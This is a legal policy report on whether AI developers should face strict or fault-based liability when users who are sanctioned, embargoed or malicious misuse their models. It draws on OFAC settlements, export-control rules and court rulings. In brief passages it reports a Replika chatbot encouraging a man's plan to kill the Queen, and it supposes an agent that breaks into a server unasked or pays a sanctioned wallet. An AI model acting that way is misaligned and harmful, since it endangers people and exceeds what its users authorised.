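# Strict versus fault-based liability for AI developers whose systems aid sanctioned or malicious users

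## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Companies that develop AI models sell access to many people they never meet, and a few of those people are criminals, weapons makers or residents of countries under sanctions. Lawmakers can use two broad rules to decide whether a company is liable for serving them. Under strict liability, a company is liable for an act or result even if it neither knew of it nor was careless. Under fault-based liability, it is liable only if it had a culpable state of mind or failed to take reasonable care. People disagree about which rule should govern AI providers. American sanctions law offers some evidence, because the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that administers and enforces sanctions, can already impose civil penalties on firms that did not know they were breaking the rules.

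Suppose an American company sells access to its AI model for $2,000 a month. A trading firm in Dubai signs up, passes the company's checks and pays on time for a year. The firm is a front for a missile maker on the US sanctions list, and the missile maker's engineers use the model to debug their software. The AI company doesn't know this, and a careful competitor would have missed it too.

Under a fault-based rule, the company owes nothing. Under the strict rule, it has violated sanctions law, and OFAC may fine it for each violation. OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) gives the maximum fine as $377,700 per violation at the January 2025 rate, many times what the customer paid. OFAC may instead send a warning letter or do nothing, so the company may pay less than the maximum or nothing at all.

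Something similar happened at Extreme Networks, a North Carolina seller of networking equipment and cloud services. Mr. Sanctions' *Extreme Networks Settles with OFAC for $1,529,685 for Apparent Violations* (2026), an account on a specialist website, describes nine orders for hardware, software and cloud subscriptions that named one Russian company as the end user while the goods went to another, the missile manufacturer MMZA. But OFAC found that Extreme had shown reckless disregard for sanctions. Staff at its own Russian subsidiary had entered the false name in the customer database, and seven of the nine orders carried MMZA's email addresses or its Moscow office address.

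Pegasus Worldwide Logistics, a Californian freight forwarder with about a dozen employees, is closer to the AI company in the example. It arranged the shipment of a machine from a Chinese supplier without recognising that the supplier was under sanctions. Mr. Sanctions' *Pegasus Worldwide Logistics Settles with OFAC for $175,015 for Apparent Violations* (2026) attributes this to serious gaps in the firm's compliance program. The $175,015 settlement also covered its failure to answer an OFAC subpoena fully for six months. Pegasus was careless too, so neither case shows how OFAC treats a firm that did everything right.

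### Three kinds of prohibited actor

A prohibited actor is a person a provider may not serve, because of who they are, where they are or what they use the system for.

Listed persons are people and organisations that a government names on a sanctions list. The main American list, the SDN List, has thousands of names, and US persons generally may not deal with anyone on it, however harmless the product. OFAC (2026) reached a $1,720,000 settlement with IMG Academy, a Florida school and athletic training facility, over five years of dealings with two people it had sanctioned for ties to a Mexican drug cartel. In October 2026 OFAC added the International Criminal Court to the list. The same notice, OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* (2026) with Pegasus, announced a licence for certain telecommunications and enterprise software transactions with the court, because an American software seller could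 otherwise break the law by serving it, even if nobody suspected the judges of misusing the software.

OFAC's 50 Percent Rule extends the same ban to any entity in which blocked persons together own half or more, so searching the list for a customer's name is not enough. The rule covered MMZA before the US government designated MMZA itself in June 2022, because its majority owner had been on the list since 2014.

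Some government lists carry no ban of this sort. The Pentagon's 1260H list names firms that the US government accuses of ties to the Chinese military, including Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. OpenAI and Google supply AI services to those firms' Singapore subsidiaries, and the sales are legal, according to Constantin's *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (2026). Export controls (rules that require a licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad or to certain users) target specific entities and locations, and Singapore is not one of those locations, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses its contracts to restrict sales further than the law requires. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any company more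 than 50% owned by firms headquartered in regions Anthropic does not serve, such as China. A subsidiary that gains access despite this rule breaches Anthropic's terms of service, but that breach does not by itself mean Anthropic has violated sanctions.

Customers in embargoed territories are restricted because of their location. An embargoed territory is a country or region with which a government bans nearly all dealings, such as Cuba or North Korea. OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* (2026) with TradeStation Securities, a brokerage, concerned 481 apparent violations in one year, all from serving people in Iran, Syria and Crimea. The firm paid $1,110,661. Most of these customers need not have done anything wrong, and someone a firm cannot serve in Tehran may be an ordinary customer after moving to Lisbon.

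A malicious user intends to do harm with the system, such as defrauding pensioners or breaking into a hospital's network. Such a user may be on no sanctions list and live outside any embargoed territory, so only their conduct identifies them. Listed persons and people in embargoed territories are barred before they use the system, so a provider can try to catch them at sign-up from names, ownership records, payment details and network addresses. For a malicious user, the earliest evidence may be a request to the model, and that request may be ambiguous, since a security tester and a thief can both ask how to scan a network for weak points.

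One person can belong to more than one of these groups. But a rule that works acceptably for names and places may work badly for conduct, and much of the argument about extending sanctions law to AI depends on this difference.

### What the provider knew

Lawyers grade fault by state of mind. The same Dubai front can illustrate every grade, with one fact changed each time.

| State of mind | What it means | Example |
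|---|---|---|
| No fault | The provider took reasonable care and had no reason for suspicion | The front's papers are in order and sound checks find nothing |
| Negligence | It failed to take the care a reasonable provider would take | It never compares business customers with the sanctions list |
| Recklessness | It disregarded a serious risk that was plain to see | A reviewer notices the missile maker's email addresses on the account and renews it anyway |
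| Wilful blindness | It suspected the truth and avoided confirming it | A manager with the same suspicion tells staff not to ask who owns the customer |
| Knowledge | It knew the truth and carried on | The customer admits who owns it, and the provider keeps the account for the revenue |
| Intent | It acted in order to bring about the prohibited result | A sales director helps set up the front so that the missile maker can buy access |

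"Fault-based liability" therefore covers quite different rules. A rule that requires negligence covers every row except the top one, while strict liability covers all six. A rule that requires knowledge excludes the careless provider and usually the reckless one as well.

The grades are harder to tell apart in practice. In 2020 Extreme's staff twice asked a distributor for the end user's website, and both times the distributor sent MMZA's. When they raised concerns, the distributor called it a mistake and sent another address, and Extreme approved the orders. OFAC called Extreme's conduct reckless, but accepting an answer like that is close to wilful blindness. It also matters whose knowledge counts as the firm's. Employees of the Russian subsidiary had met MMZA's staff at MMZA's offices, while the compliance team in charge of screening had missed the connection. According to a summary of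 OFAC's criteria on JD Supra, a legal commentary site, OFAC focuses on what supervisors and managers knew or had reason to know, and on whether a business arrangement shielded the firm from knowing. An AI provider could face the same difficulty if its software flagged a conversation and no employee read the flag.

Criminal cases are at the far end of the range of fault. The Department of Justice's *Russian National Arrested and Extradited to New York* (2026) announced charges against Alexander Suvorov, whom prosecutors accuse of unlawfully exporting microelectronic components to Russia through a front company in Hong Kong. If the charges are true, he was running the deception, so there is no need to ask what he should have noticed.

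### Penalties, damages and crimes

"Liable" can mean three things, and debates about AI often run them together.

A civil penalty is money that a company pays to the government for breaking a rule, whether or not anyone can show harm. Most sanctions programs rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. *Penalties* (2023), the Act's penalty section in the U.S. Code, sets the maximum civil penalty at $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Inflation adjustments have since raised the fixed sum to the $377,700 cited above.

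In sanctions law, strict liability applies only to civil penalties. The same section, as reproduced in FindLaw's *Penalties*, reserves criminal fines of up to $1 million and prison terms of up to 20 years for people who act "willfully". Paulsen, Maloney and Thibideau (2026) likewise say in *Sanctions 2026*, a practitioners' guide, that prosecutors must typically prove a wilful or knowing violation.

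Damages compensate a victim for a loss. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google for negligence and product liability, among other claims, after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot, died by suicide. A federal judge declined to dismiss the case (AI Frontiers, 2025). *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, the essay that describes the case, argues that courts and state legislators may lack the knowledge to set clear rules for AI. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, thinks general-purpose law, such as negligence and product liability, is adequate for the task.

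Extreme Networks faced two of the three at once. Besides settling with OFAC, it signed a non-prosecution agreement with the Justice Department that required it to pay about $975,722, half as a criminal fine and half as forfeiture, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026). OFAC counted the fine towards its own settlement, so the total came to about $2 million, all payable to the government.

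The distinction greatly affects how much an AI company owes. If the Dubai front used the model to steal $50 million from a bank, the maximum civil penalty for each violation would still be $377,700, because the statute bases it on a fixed sum or the price of the deal. Under a strict rule for damages, the company could owe the bank $50 million. OFAC's rule is therefore much milder than the strict damages rule for which someone might cite it as a precedent.

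### Who controls the model

Users reach a hosted model through the provider's servers, so the provider can watch how they use it and cut them off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, which are the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's output. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model without going through the developer.

A company that hosts its own models can cut off access to them, as Anthropic did in June 2026. The US Department of Commerce barred foreign nationals from using the company's newest models, Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic suspended both for all users, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* that Anthropic called the order disproportionate. The company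 announced that Fable would return worldwide on 1 July. If Anthropic had published the models' parameters, it could not have complied with the order, because copies would have been on other people's machines.

Liability can only improve choices that a firm still has. The provider of a hosted model makes a fresh choice whenever it opens an account, renews it or answers a request. The developer of an open-weight model chooses how to train and test it and whether to publish, and after that it can do almost nothing about a particular user. Strict liability would bear on the decision to publish and hardly at all on screening. (A company that hosts somebody else's open-weight model is, for these purposes, the provider of a hosted model.)

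This report covers harms that users do with a model's help. If a user asks an AI agent to break into a rival's server and it does, the user is the wrongdoer, and the question is what the provider owes for having helped. If the user asks for a sales report and the agent breaks into the server without being asked, there is no malicious user. Some bills address that situation, including a Rhode Island bill described in AI Frontiers, but it raises other problems and is outside the scope of this report.

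### What liability is for

Economists tend to see liability as a way of making people take into account the harm they cause others. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) distinguished two decisions that a liability rule can affect. Care is how safely someone carries on an activity, and the activity level is how much of it they do.

His example is drivers and pedestrians. Under negligence, a driver who takes proper care owes nothing for the accidents that happen anyway. This gives her a good reason to drive carefully but no reason to drive less, so she will go out on a whim even though every trip puts pedestrians at some risk. Under strict liability, she pays for all the accidents she causes, so she still drives carefully but also gives up trips that are worth less to her than the harm she can expect to pay for. When the injurer is a seller, strict liability reduces activity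 by raising prices. Taxi drivers who must pay for every accident raise their fares, and passengers take fewer rides.

To apply this to AI with invented numbers, suppose reasonable screening costs a provider $2 per account, and one account in 100,000 still goes to somebody who uses the model to steal $500,000 from strangers, so the expected harm is $5 per account. Under negligence the provider counts only the $2, so it will serve a customer whose account is worth $4 after all other costs. Under strict liability it counts $7 and turns that customer away or charges more. In symbols, if *s* accounts bring a benefit *B(s)*, screening costs *x* per account and the expected harm per account is *p(x)h*, the best social outcome maximises *B(s) − s[x + p(x)h]*. A provider under strict liability maximises the same expression, but a provider under negligence that has taken due care maximises *B(s) −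 sx* and therefore opens too many accounts.

The result depends on assumptions that fit AI providers imperfectly. Shavell leaves out risk aversion and the cost of running the legal system, and he assumes that injurers pay exactly the losses they cause. A civil penalty is not set to match the loss, so it may discourage too much activity or too little. Shavell also assumes that injurers do the harm themselves, whereas here a user does it on purpose. The provider cannot raise the price only for thieves, so the other 99,999 customers pay the $5 too. Where victims can also reduce the risk, as a bank can by tightening its own security, Shavell showed that neither rule leads both sides to the right level of activity.

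The line between care and activity also depends on what courts choose to examine. Offering anonymous accounts looks like a choice about activity, but it becomes a question of care if a judge asks whether a reasonable provider would have offered them. Negligence law can then apply.

Outside sanctions law, courts generally require an activity to be both dangerous and uncommon before they impose strict liability rather than negligence. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that they should not require it to be uncommon. AI subscriptions are now an everyday purchase, so a victim claiming strict liability under the current rule would probably lose, however dangerous the model.

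## When serving a sanctioned user is a violation without knowledge

An American company can violate sanctions law through activity that is neither dangerous nor uncommon, such as selling car stereos. In most civil cases, not knowing who the buyer was is no defence. The main exception covers some sales through middlemen in other countries. It matters a good deal for AI because using a middleman is an obvious way for a prohibited actor to get an account.

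### What OFAC has to prove

A ban under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act begins when the President declares a national emergency over a threat from abroad and issues an executive order, as President Clinton did for Iran in 1995. OFAC then turns the order into regulations. In a civil case, OFAC has to show that the ban applied to the person it accuses and covered what that person did. A licence or an exemption can still make the dealing lawful.

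The bans apply to US persons: citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under American law (including their foreign branches), and anyone physically in the United States. The Iran and Cuba programs also cover foreign companies that Americans own or control. A foreign firm outside these categories can still be liable, because the penalty section in Title 50 of the U.S. Code makes it unlawful to "cause a violation" as well as to commit one. If a reseller in Toronto hides its Iranian customers from an American AI company, the reseller causes the American company to supply Iran. Foreign firms often violate US sanctions this way, according to *So Your AI Agent Sent Stablecoin to an Iranian Wallet* (Enzer, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026).

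The ban on dealing with listed persons and the embargo on Iran both cover services as well as goods, whether supplied directly or through someone else. Access to a hosted model is a service, so it falls under both.

The company's civil liability does not depend on what it knew. The Act's civil provision applies to "any person who commits an unlawful act" and does not mention state of mind. Paulsen and colleagues conclude that OFAC can impose a civil penalty even on someone who had no reason to know of the violation. The AI company whose customer is a Dubai front can therefore cite the soundness of its checks only to argue for a smaller penalty or none.

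A customer may be lawful on Monday and prohibited on Tuesday because OFAC added a name to its list overnight. Paulsen and colleagues note that OFAC considers how recent the prohibition was when it decides how to respond, but serving the customer on Tuesday is still a violation. In April 2024 Congress gave the government ten years to bring a case, so serving an account today could lead to a penalty in 2036.

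A few civil charges depend on state of mind. The Act also prohibits attempts, and the D.C. Circuit noted in *Epsilon Electronics, Inc. v. United States Department of the Treasury* (2017) that an attempt requires a culpable mental state and a substantial step towards the violation. The court gave the example of a merchant who has signed a contract with an Iranian business but has not yet shipped anything.

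Criminal liability requires wilfulness, which courts generally take to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. Wilful blindness can substitute for knowledge. Enzer and colleagues give the example of a company that knows its AI agent deals with poorly vetted parties in high-risk places and deliberately avoids screening them.

### Epsilon and sales through a third country

Under the Iran regulations, a sale to someone in another country, such as a distributor in Dubai, differs from a sale to Iran in that it counts as a prohibited export only if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that the goods or services are "intended specifically" for Iran. *Epsilon* is the leading case on this standard.

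Epsilon Electronics, a California wholesaler of car audio and video equipment, sent 39 shipments worth about $3.4 million to Asra International, a Dubai distributor, between 2008 and 2012. On its English-language website, Asra listed one address in Dubai and one in Tehran, and claimed to have the broadest distribution network of its kind in Iran. Every dealer listed on the site was in Iran. Epsilon had copied photographs from the site into a gallery on its own website labelled "Iran". OFAC fined Epsilon about $4 million. Epsilon denied knowing that Asra sold in Iran, and argued that OFAC had not shown that any of the 39 shipments reached Iran.

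The court held that OFAC did not need to show that Epsilon's goods arrived in Iran. Judge Griffith reasoned that a company exports goods to Iran when it puts them in transit with Iran as the intended destination, just as you have sent your brother a birthday card once you mail it, even if it hasn't arrived. Epsilon also claimed an exception for goods that enter a foreign distributor's general inventory. The court found no such exception where the seller has reason to know that the distributor intends to send the goods on to Iran.

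On this basis the court upheld OFAC's findings on the first 34 shipments, but not on the last five, from 2012. In emails from around that time, an Asra manager had told Epsilon about a shop he was opening in Dubai. He worried that the equipment wouldn't survive the heat there and mentioned customers from Africa and Central Asia. Epsilon might have believed that these five shipments were for the shop. OFAC's lawyer said the agency had not found the emails credible, but OFAC had never explained why. The court did not decide whether Epsilon was liable for the five. It sent the entire penalty back to OFAC for reconsideration, according to CM Trade Law's *D.C. Circuit Finds Part of OFAC Penalty Arbitrary, Capricious* (2017). Judge Silberman, dissenting in part, would have sent back the findings on all 39 shipments, because he thought OFAC had not made clear whether it had found that the goods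 reached Iran.

Griffith wrote that nobody argued the third-country rule was "a strict-liability rule". But the rule protects a seller less than an ordinary negligence claim does. A victim who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant was more likely than not careless. A court reviewing OFAC upholds a finding that rests on "more than a scintilla" of evidence, even if the judges think the evidence as a whole points the other way. Epsilon won on the five shipments because OFAC had failed to explain itself, and a better-drafted notice might have fixed that.

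The exception is also limited to the ban on supplying a place. The rules on listed persons generally have no equivalent, so the exception would not help the AI company that served the missile maker's front.

### Export controls and remote access

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers most American export controls, and its rules mix strict and fault-based liability. A company that ships a controlled item without the required licence can face a civil penalty even if it did not know it needed the licence. The D.C. Circuit accepted strict civil liability under an earlier export statute in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993). But many rules about what a buyer will do with an item apply only if the exporter has "knowledge". BIS defines knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and it infers that awareness if an exporter consciously disregarded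 the facts or avoided learning them.

This division makes some sense, because an exporter can look up the item and the destination before shipping, but not the buyer's plans. Similarly, an AI provider can check names and places more easily than intentions.

For hosted software, though, BIS long held that there was usually no export to regulate. Its regulations define an export as an actual shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States. When a person in Shanghai uses a program on a server in Virginia, only the results leave the country. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) traces this position through three advisory opinions. In 2009 BIS concluded that a company renting out computing power does not export the data its customers produce with it. In 2011 it added that such a company needs no export licence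 merely because its foreign IT staff can see customers' controlled data. In 2014 it concluded that letting people use software in the cloud is not an export of the software, provided they cannot download it.

The same login can therefore be lawful under export controls and unlawful under sanctions. When a user in Tehran logs in to a program hosted in Virginia, the company hasn't exported the program, but it has supplied a service to Iran.

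The position became controversial after 2022, when BIS restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China but Chinese firms could still rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate foreign persons' remote access to items under American export jurisdiction where the Secretary of Commerce determines that their use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. By March it was waiting in the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins. In mid-2026 Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), a bill-tracking entry, listed no action after 13 January. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, as they did after the Senate failed to act on an earlier version in 2024.

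The bill's sponsors talk mostly about chips, but BIS could use it to write rules for chatbots too, because a model on an American server is an item in the United States. It is unclear what the provider would need to have known. The *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), as printed in the Congressional Record, covers access by a foreign person "on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". Grammatically, these words describe the user's state of mind. But people nearly always log in to a service on purpose, so on that reading the words would exclude almost nobody. If they describe the provider's state of mind instead, the bill requires at least negligence, and a careful provider would not be liable. BIS would probably have to settle the question in its regulations. The bill expressly leaves the mental state required for criminal liability unchanged.

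The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has meanwhile acted under its existing powers. Its interim rule of November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if the exporter has "knowledge" that they will go to a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies, among others, access to a significant amount of computing power. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly what 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. An operator also needs a licence if it starts serving such customers after the chips arrive, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

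This rule is fault-based and controls chips rather than logins. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule narrows the old position on hosted software but does not end it. The rule also deletes a control category that the Biden administration created in January 2025 for the parameters of some AI models.

The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to suspend two models suggests that Commerce may sometimes interpret its powers more broadly. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority. If Commerce can already control remote access to models, the Remote Access Security Act is less necessary than its sponsors believe.

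According to an article in Lawfare, it is "far from clear" that using a model remotely is an export, but the model's answers could be exports themselves. The export regulations cover "technology", which includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that explained how to build a controlled hacking tool could qualify. I think this theory would be more troublesome for providers than a ban on access, because each answer could be a separate export and a civil penalty for an unlicensed export does not require knowledge.

 

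Another bill would try to improve detection without changing liability. The Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation could once fine a firm only if the firm knew, or had reasonable cause to suspect, that it was breaching financial sanctions. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Parliament removed that condition for breaches from 15 June 2022 onwards. Criminal liability still generally requires knowledge or reasonable cause to suspect, which is a lower bar than the wilfulness required for criminal liability in the United States.

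A breach of the new rule can be very small. In an early case, in August 2023, the office publicly named Wise, a payments company, over a £250 cash withdrawal from a business account. The government had listed the person behind the business only the day before the withdrawal. The office did not fine Wise.

The EU kept a fault-based rule. Article 10 of its main Russia trade regulation, Regulation 833/2014, excuses people from all liability if they did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that their actions would breach it. Directive 2024/1226 requires member states to criminalize intentional violations. It requires them to criminalize seriously negligent violations only for trade in military items or in dual-use goods and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. Member states may exempt violations worth less than €10,000 from criminal penalties.

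These rules now apply to AI directly. In October 2025 the EU banned its providers from supplying AI services to the Russian government and to companies and other organisations established in Russia. The ban is in Regulation 833/2014, so Article 10 applies to it. If a French developer sells model access to a company in Kazakhstan that is secretly buying for a Moscow manufacturer, the developer is not liable as long as the paperwork was in order and nothing looked suspicious. An American developer that unknowingly made the same kind of sale to a company buying for a manufacturer on OFAC's list would be liable.

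### Four ways to serve a prohibited user

In the simplest case, an American provider commits a violation by serving an ordinary chatbot subscriber who is a listed person, or who is in Iran when no licence applies. Serving a subscriber in Tehran is a violation even if they use a virtual private network to convince the provider that they are in Frankfurt, because the service still goes to Iran.

A provider that serves an unlisted fraudster in Ohio doesn't violate sanctions, even if it knows about the fraud. OFAC could later list the fraudster, but that would affect only what the provider did afterwards. The strict rule in sanctions law therefore doesn't cover most malicious users, and applying it to them would require a new rule.

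Export controls fill a small part of this gap. They forbid US persons to support certain activities, such as missile development in particular countries, even if no controlled item leaves the United States. This ban requires knowledge, so a provider that learns a customer is using its chatbot to design such missiles could violate it by continuing the service.

Making the account free changes little, because the bans cover unpaid services too, and the Act's fixed maximum penalty still applies when the alternative maximum, twice the transaction's value, is zero. A free account may leave the provider without a bank card or billing address to check. A court applying a negligence rule might therefore accept that a reasonable provider would have missed the user, but under the strict rule that argument is relevant only to the penalty.

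Sales through resellers are a harder case for hosted models. Epsilon had nothing more to do with its car stereos once they reached Dubai, but an AI company that sells through a Dubai reseller may still answer every request from the reseller's customers on its own servers. If some of those customers are in Iran, the company could argue that it sold to a person in a third country and had no reason to know about them. OFAC could reply that the company supplied Iran directly each time it answered a request, so the exception never applied. *Epsilon* does not settle this question, because the goods in that case went through a distributor.

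The provider's records could count against it even if the exception applies. Asra's public website was enough to give Epsilon reason to know, and network addresses in Iran, recorded in the provider's own logs, look like stronger evidence. The provider would have a better defence if its reseller had customers in many countries than if it sold only to Iranians, although the court left open whether knowing that a distributor sells *predominantly* to Iran is enough by itself.

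When an AI agent makes a prohibited payment, it raises the question of who committed the violation. Enzer and colleagues imagine an agent that sends stablecoins (digital tokens pegged to a currency) to one of two wallets that OFAC has linked to Iran's central bank. Nobody at the company chose the payee or looked at the payment. That hardly affects civil liability, because OFAC can impose a civil penalty without finding that anyone knew about the violation.

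They expect the authorities to look at who controlled the payment, who had access to warning signs and who benefited. The company that deployed the agent would usually come first, since it funds the wallet and sets the spending limits. A wallet provider could also be exposed if it signs transactions or could have blocked them. The developer of the underlying model isn't on their list. By the same reasoning, a developer that only supplies the model has little control over the payment, while one that also runs the agent and holds the wallet is much like a deployer. OFAC might still accuse a developer of causing the deployer's violation, but that would be a weak claim if the deployer chose the task and skipped the screening.

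### Exemptions for information and communication

The Act does not allow the President to regulate, directly or indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format, including publications, films and news feeds. A chatbot mostly produces text, so a provider might argue that its answers are exempt.

OFAC's regulations make this argument difficult. They limit the exemption to materials fully created and in existence at the date of the transaction, and exclude work that substantively alters or enhances them. Selling an existing novel to a reader in Tehran is exempt, but editing the reader's manuscript for a fee might not be. A chatbot writes its answer after the user asks, which looks more like editing. The published parameters of an open-weight model fit OFAC's test better because they are complete before anyone downloads them.

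Courts have sometimes read the exemption more broadly. In 2020 federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked the Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, partly because they would indirectly regulate the films, photographs and other material that users shared. But those users were exchanging material with one another, while a chatbot user is buying a service from a company. The exemption might protect a tool for distributing finished articles, but it seems a weak basis for selling coding help to a missile maker.

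Iran General License D-2 is more promising for ordinary Iranians. A general licence permits a class of transactions without an application. OFAC issued this one in September 2022, during protests in Iran, to help people there communicate. It covers software and services incident to communication over the internet, whether free or paid. Its examples include messaging, social media, video conferencing, online learning and automated translation.

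The licence was issued two months before ChatGPT's release and does not list AI assistants among its examples. It clearly covers a translation tool built on a language model. Whether it covers a general chatbot is less certain, because the same account can translate a message to a relative abroad, teach algebra or debug a factory's control software, and only some of those uses have much to do with communication. The licence generally excludes listed persons, and it excludes many services that the provider knows or has reason to know are for the Iranian government.

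A provider that misreads the licence cannot plead honest mistake, because the underlying ban applies regardless of fault. It can instead ask OFAC for a specific licence. Paulsen and colleagues advise applicants to give the names and addresses of everyone involved in the proposed transaction. This is feasible for a bank making a single payment, but would be hardly feasible for a chatbot provider with a million users it has not met.

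## When liability for a user's wrongdoing requires knowledge or carelessness

Sanctions law doesn't cover a fraudster in Ohio who isn't on a sanctions list, so his victims would have to sue the AI provider under ordinary liability rules, which require fault. They could claim that the provider aided the fraud, but they would have to show that it knew about the fraud and, usually, that it came close to wanting the fraud to succeed. They could also claim negligence, which requires only carelessness, but they would first have to show that the provider owed them a duty of care.

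### Aiding a wrongdoer: Twitter v. Taamneh

In 2017 Abdulkadir Masharipov killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul on behalf of the Islamic State (ISIS). The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Twitter and Google, which owns YouTube, under a 2016 amendment to the Antiterrorism Act. The amendment lets American victims claim damages from anyone who aids an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family alleged that ISIS had recruited and raised money on the platforms for years, that the companies knew this, and that their recommendation algorithms showed ISIS videos to the people most likely to want them.

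The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). It started from a test in *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983) that Congress had endorsed. The court in *Halberstam* held a burglar's partner liable after he killed a man whose house he had broken into. She hadn't been there and hadn't known about it, but she had kept the books for his trade in stolen goods for years.

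The *Halberstam* test requires that the wrongdoer committed a wrong that caused an injury, that the helper was generally aware of playing a role in something illegal, and that the helper knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong itself. To decide whether help was substantial, courts consider the kind of act assisted, the amount and duration of the help, and the helper's presence, relationship with the wrongdoer and state of mind.

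Alassaf's family satisfied the first two elements because ISIS had committed a wrong and the companies knew that they played some part in what ISIS did. The claim failed on the third. The court treated knowledge and assistance as a sliding scale, on which weaker assistance requires stronger proof of a guilty mind, and it found both weak. ISIS used accounts open to anybody, and the algorithms matched its videos to viewers as they did everyone else's. The family didn't allege that ISIS had used the platforms to plan the Reina attack, or that the companies wanted it to happen. They mainly complained that the companies had done too little to remove ISIS, but they identified no duty to cut off customers who were using the service for illicit ends. If general awareness were enough, each company would have been liable for every ISIS attack in the world.

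An article in Lawfare argues that the court effectively rewrote the statutory test Congress had chosen. Before the ruling, some lower courts had allowed claims based on arm's-length dealings with the general public.

Like Twitter, a company that supplies a model offers the same service to everyone on the same terms. But Twitter carried messages that ISIS had written, whereas a model writes the answer itself. If a user asks how to attack a particular nightclub and the model produces a plan, the plan is substantial help with that specific attack. The company may still know nothing about it, because no employee has read the conversation. *Taamneh* would then probably protect the company, unless a court treated a flag from its monitoring software as the company's knowledge.

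In England, Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot on the Replika app that he meant to kill the Queen, and it replied "That's very wise." Police later found him with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence and arrested him. Krook (2026) points out in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that a human who said such things would probably have been guilty as an accessory, since English courts have treated even slight encouragement as enough. But an accessory must also intend to assist or encourage the crime. The law does not recognise software as having intent, and the judge did not focus on Replika's liability. Krook proposes filling this gap partly with strict-liability offences for developers, covering public harm and systemic risks.

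### Guns, morphine and music

A later ruling makes aiding claims harder still. Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers for aiding illegal sales to traffickers who supplied drug cartels. A federal statute protects gun makers from most lawsuits over criminal misuse of their products, so Mexico had to show that the manufacturers had knowingly taken part in violations of gun-sale laws. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held unanimously that Mexico's complaint did not plausibly allege this.

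Justice Kagan's opinion, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces at length, accepts that some gun dealers sell to traffickers, and that the manufacturers know this and could do more to find those dealers. This was not enough to make the manufacturers liable, because they sold to independent distributors rather than to the dealers, and Mexico hadn't named any rogue dealer or any particular sale that a manufacturer had assisted.

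Kagan contrasted this with *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), in which the court upheld a mail-order pharmacy's conviction for helping Dr. Tate, a small-town doctor, distribute morphine illegally. An average physician needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. The pharmacy sold Tate 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. It also gave him discounts on his biggest orders and pressed him to buy, even though the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a supplier. An AI company that noticed a customer generating millions of scam messages and offered him a volume discount would be in a similar position.

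The March 2026 ruling in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* is the most generous to service providers. Over two years, Sony and other record labels sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices that its subscribers were sharing music illegally. Cox cut off 32 subscribers for this and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury had awarded the labels $1 billion.

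The Supreme Court reversed the judgment. It held that a provider is liable for contributing to a user's copyright infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way, which can be proved only by showing that it induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to infringement. Knowing about an infringing account and keeping it open is not enough. The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make it harder to hold AI companies liable when their users infringe copyright (*Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, 2026).

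In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, Ochoa (2026) mainly criticizes the majority for ignoring the difference between a product and a service. Sony, which won a similar case in 1984 over its Betamax video recorder, had no further involvement with a recorder after selling it. Cox dealt with its subscribers every month and could stop serving them. The same criticism would apply to hosted models, but not to open-weight ones, whose developers are more like Sony.

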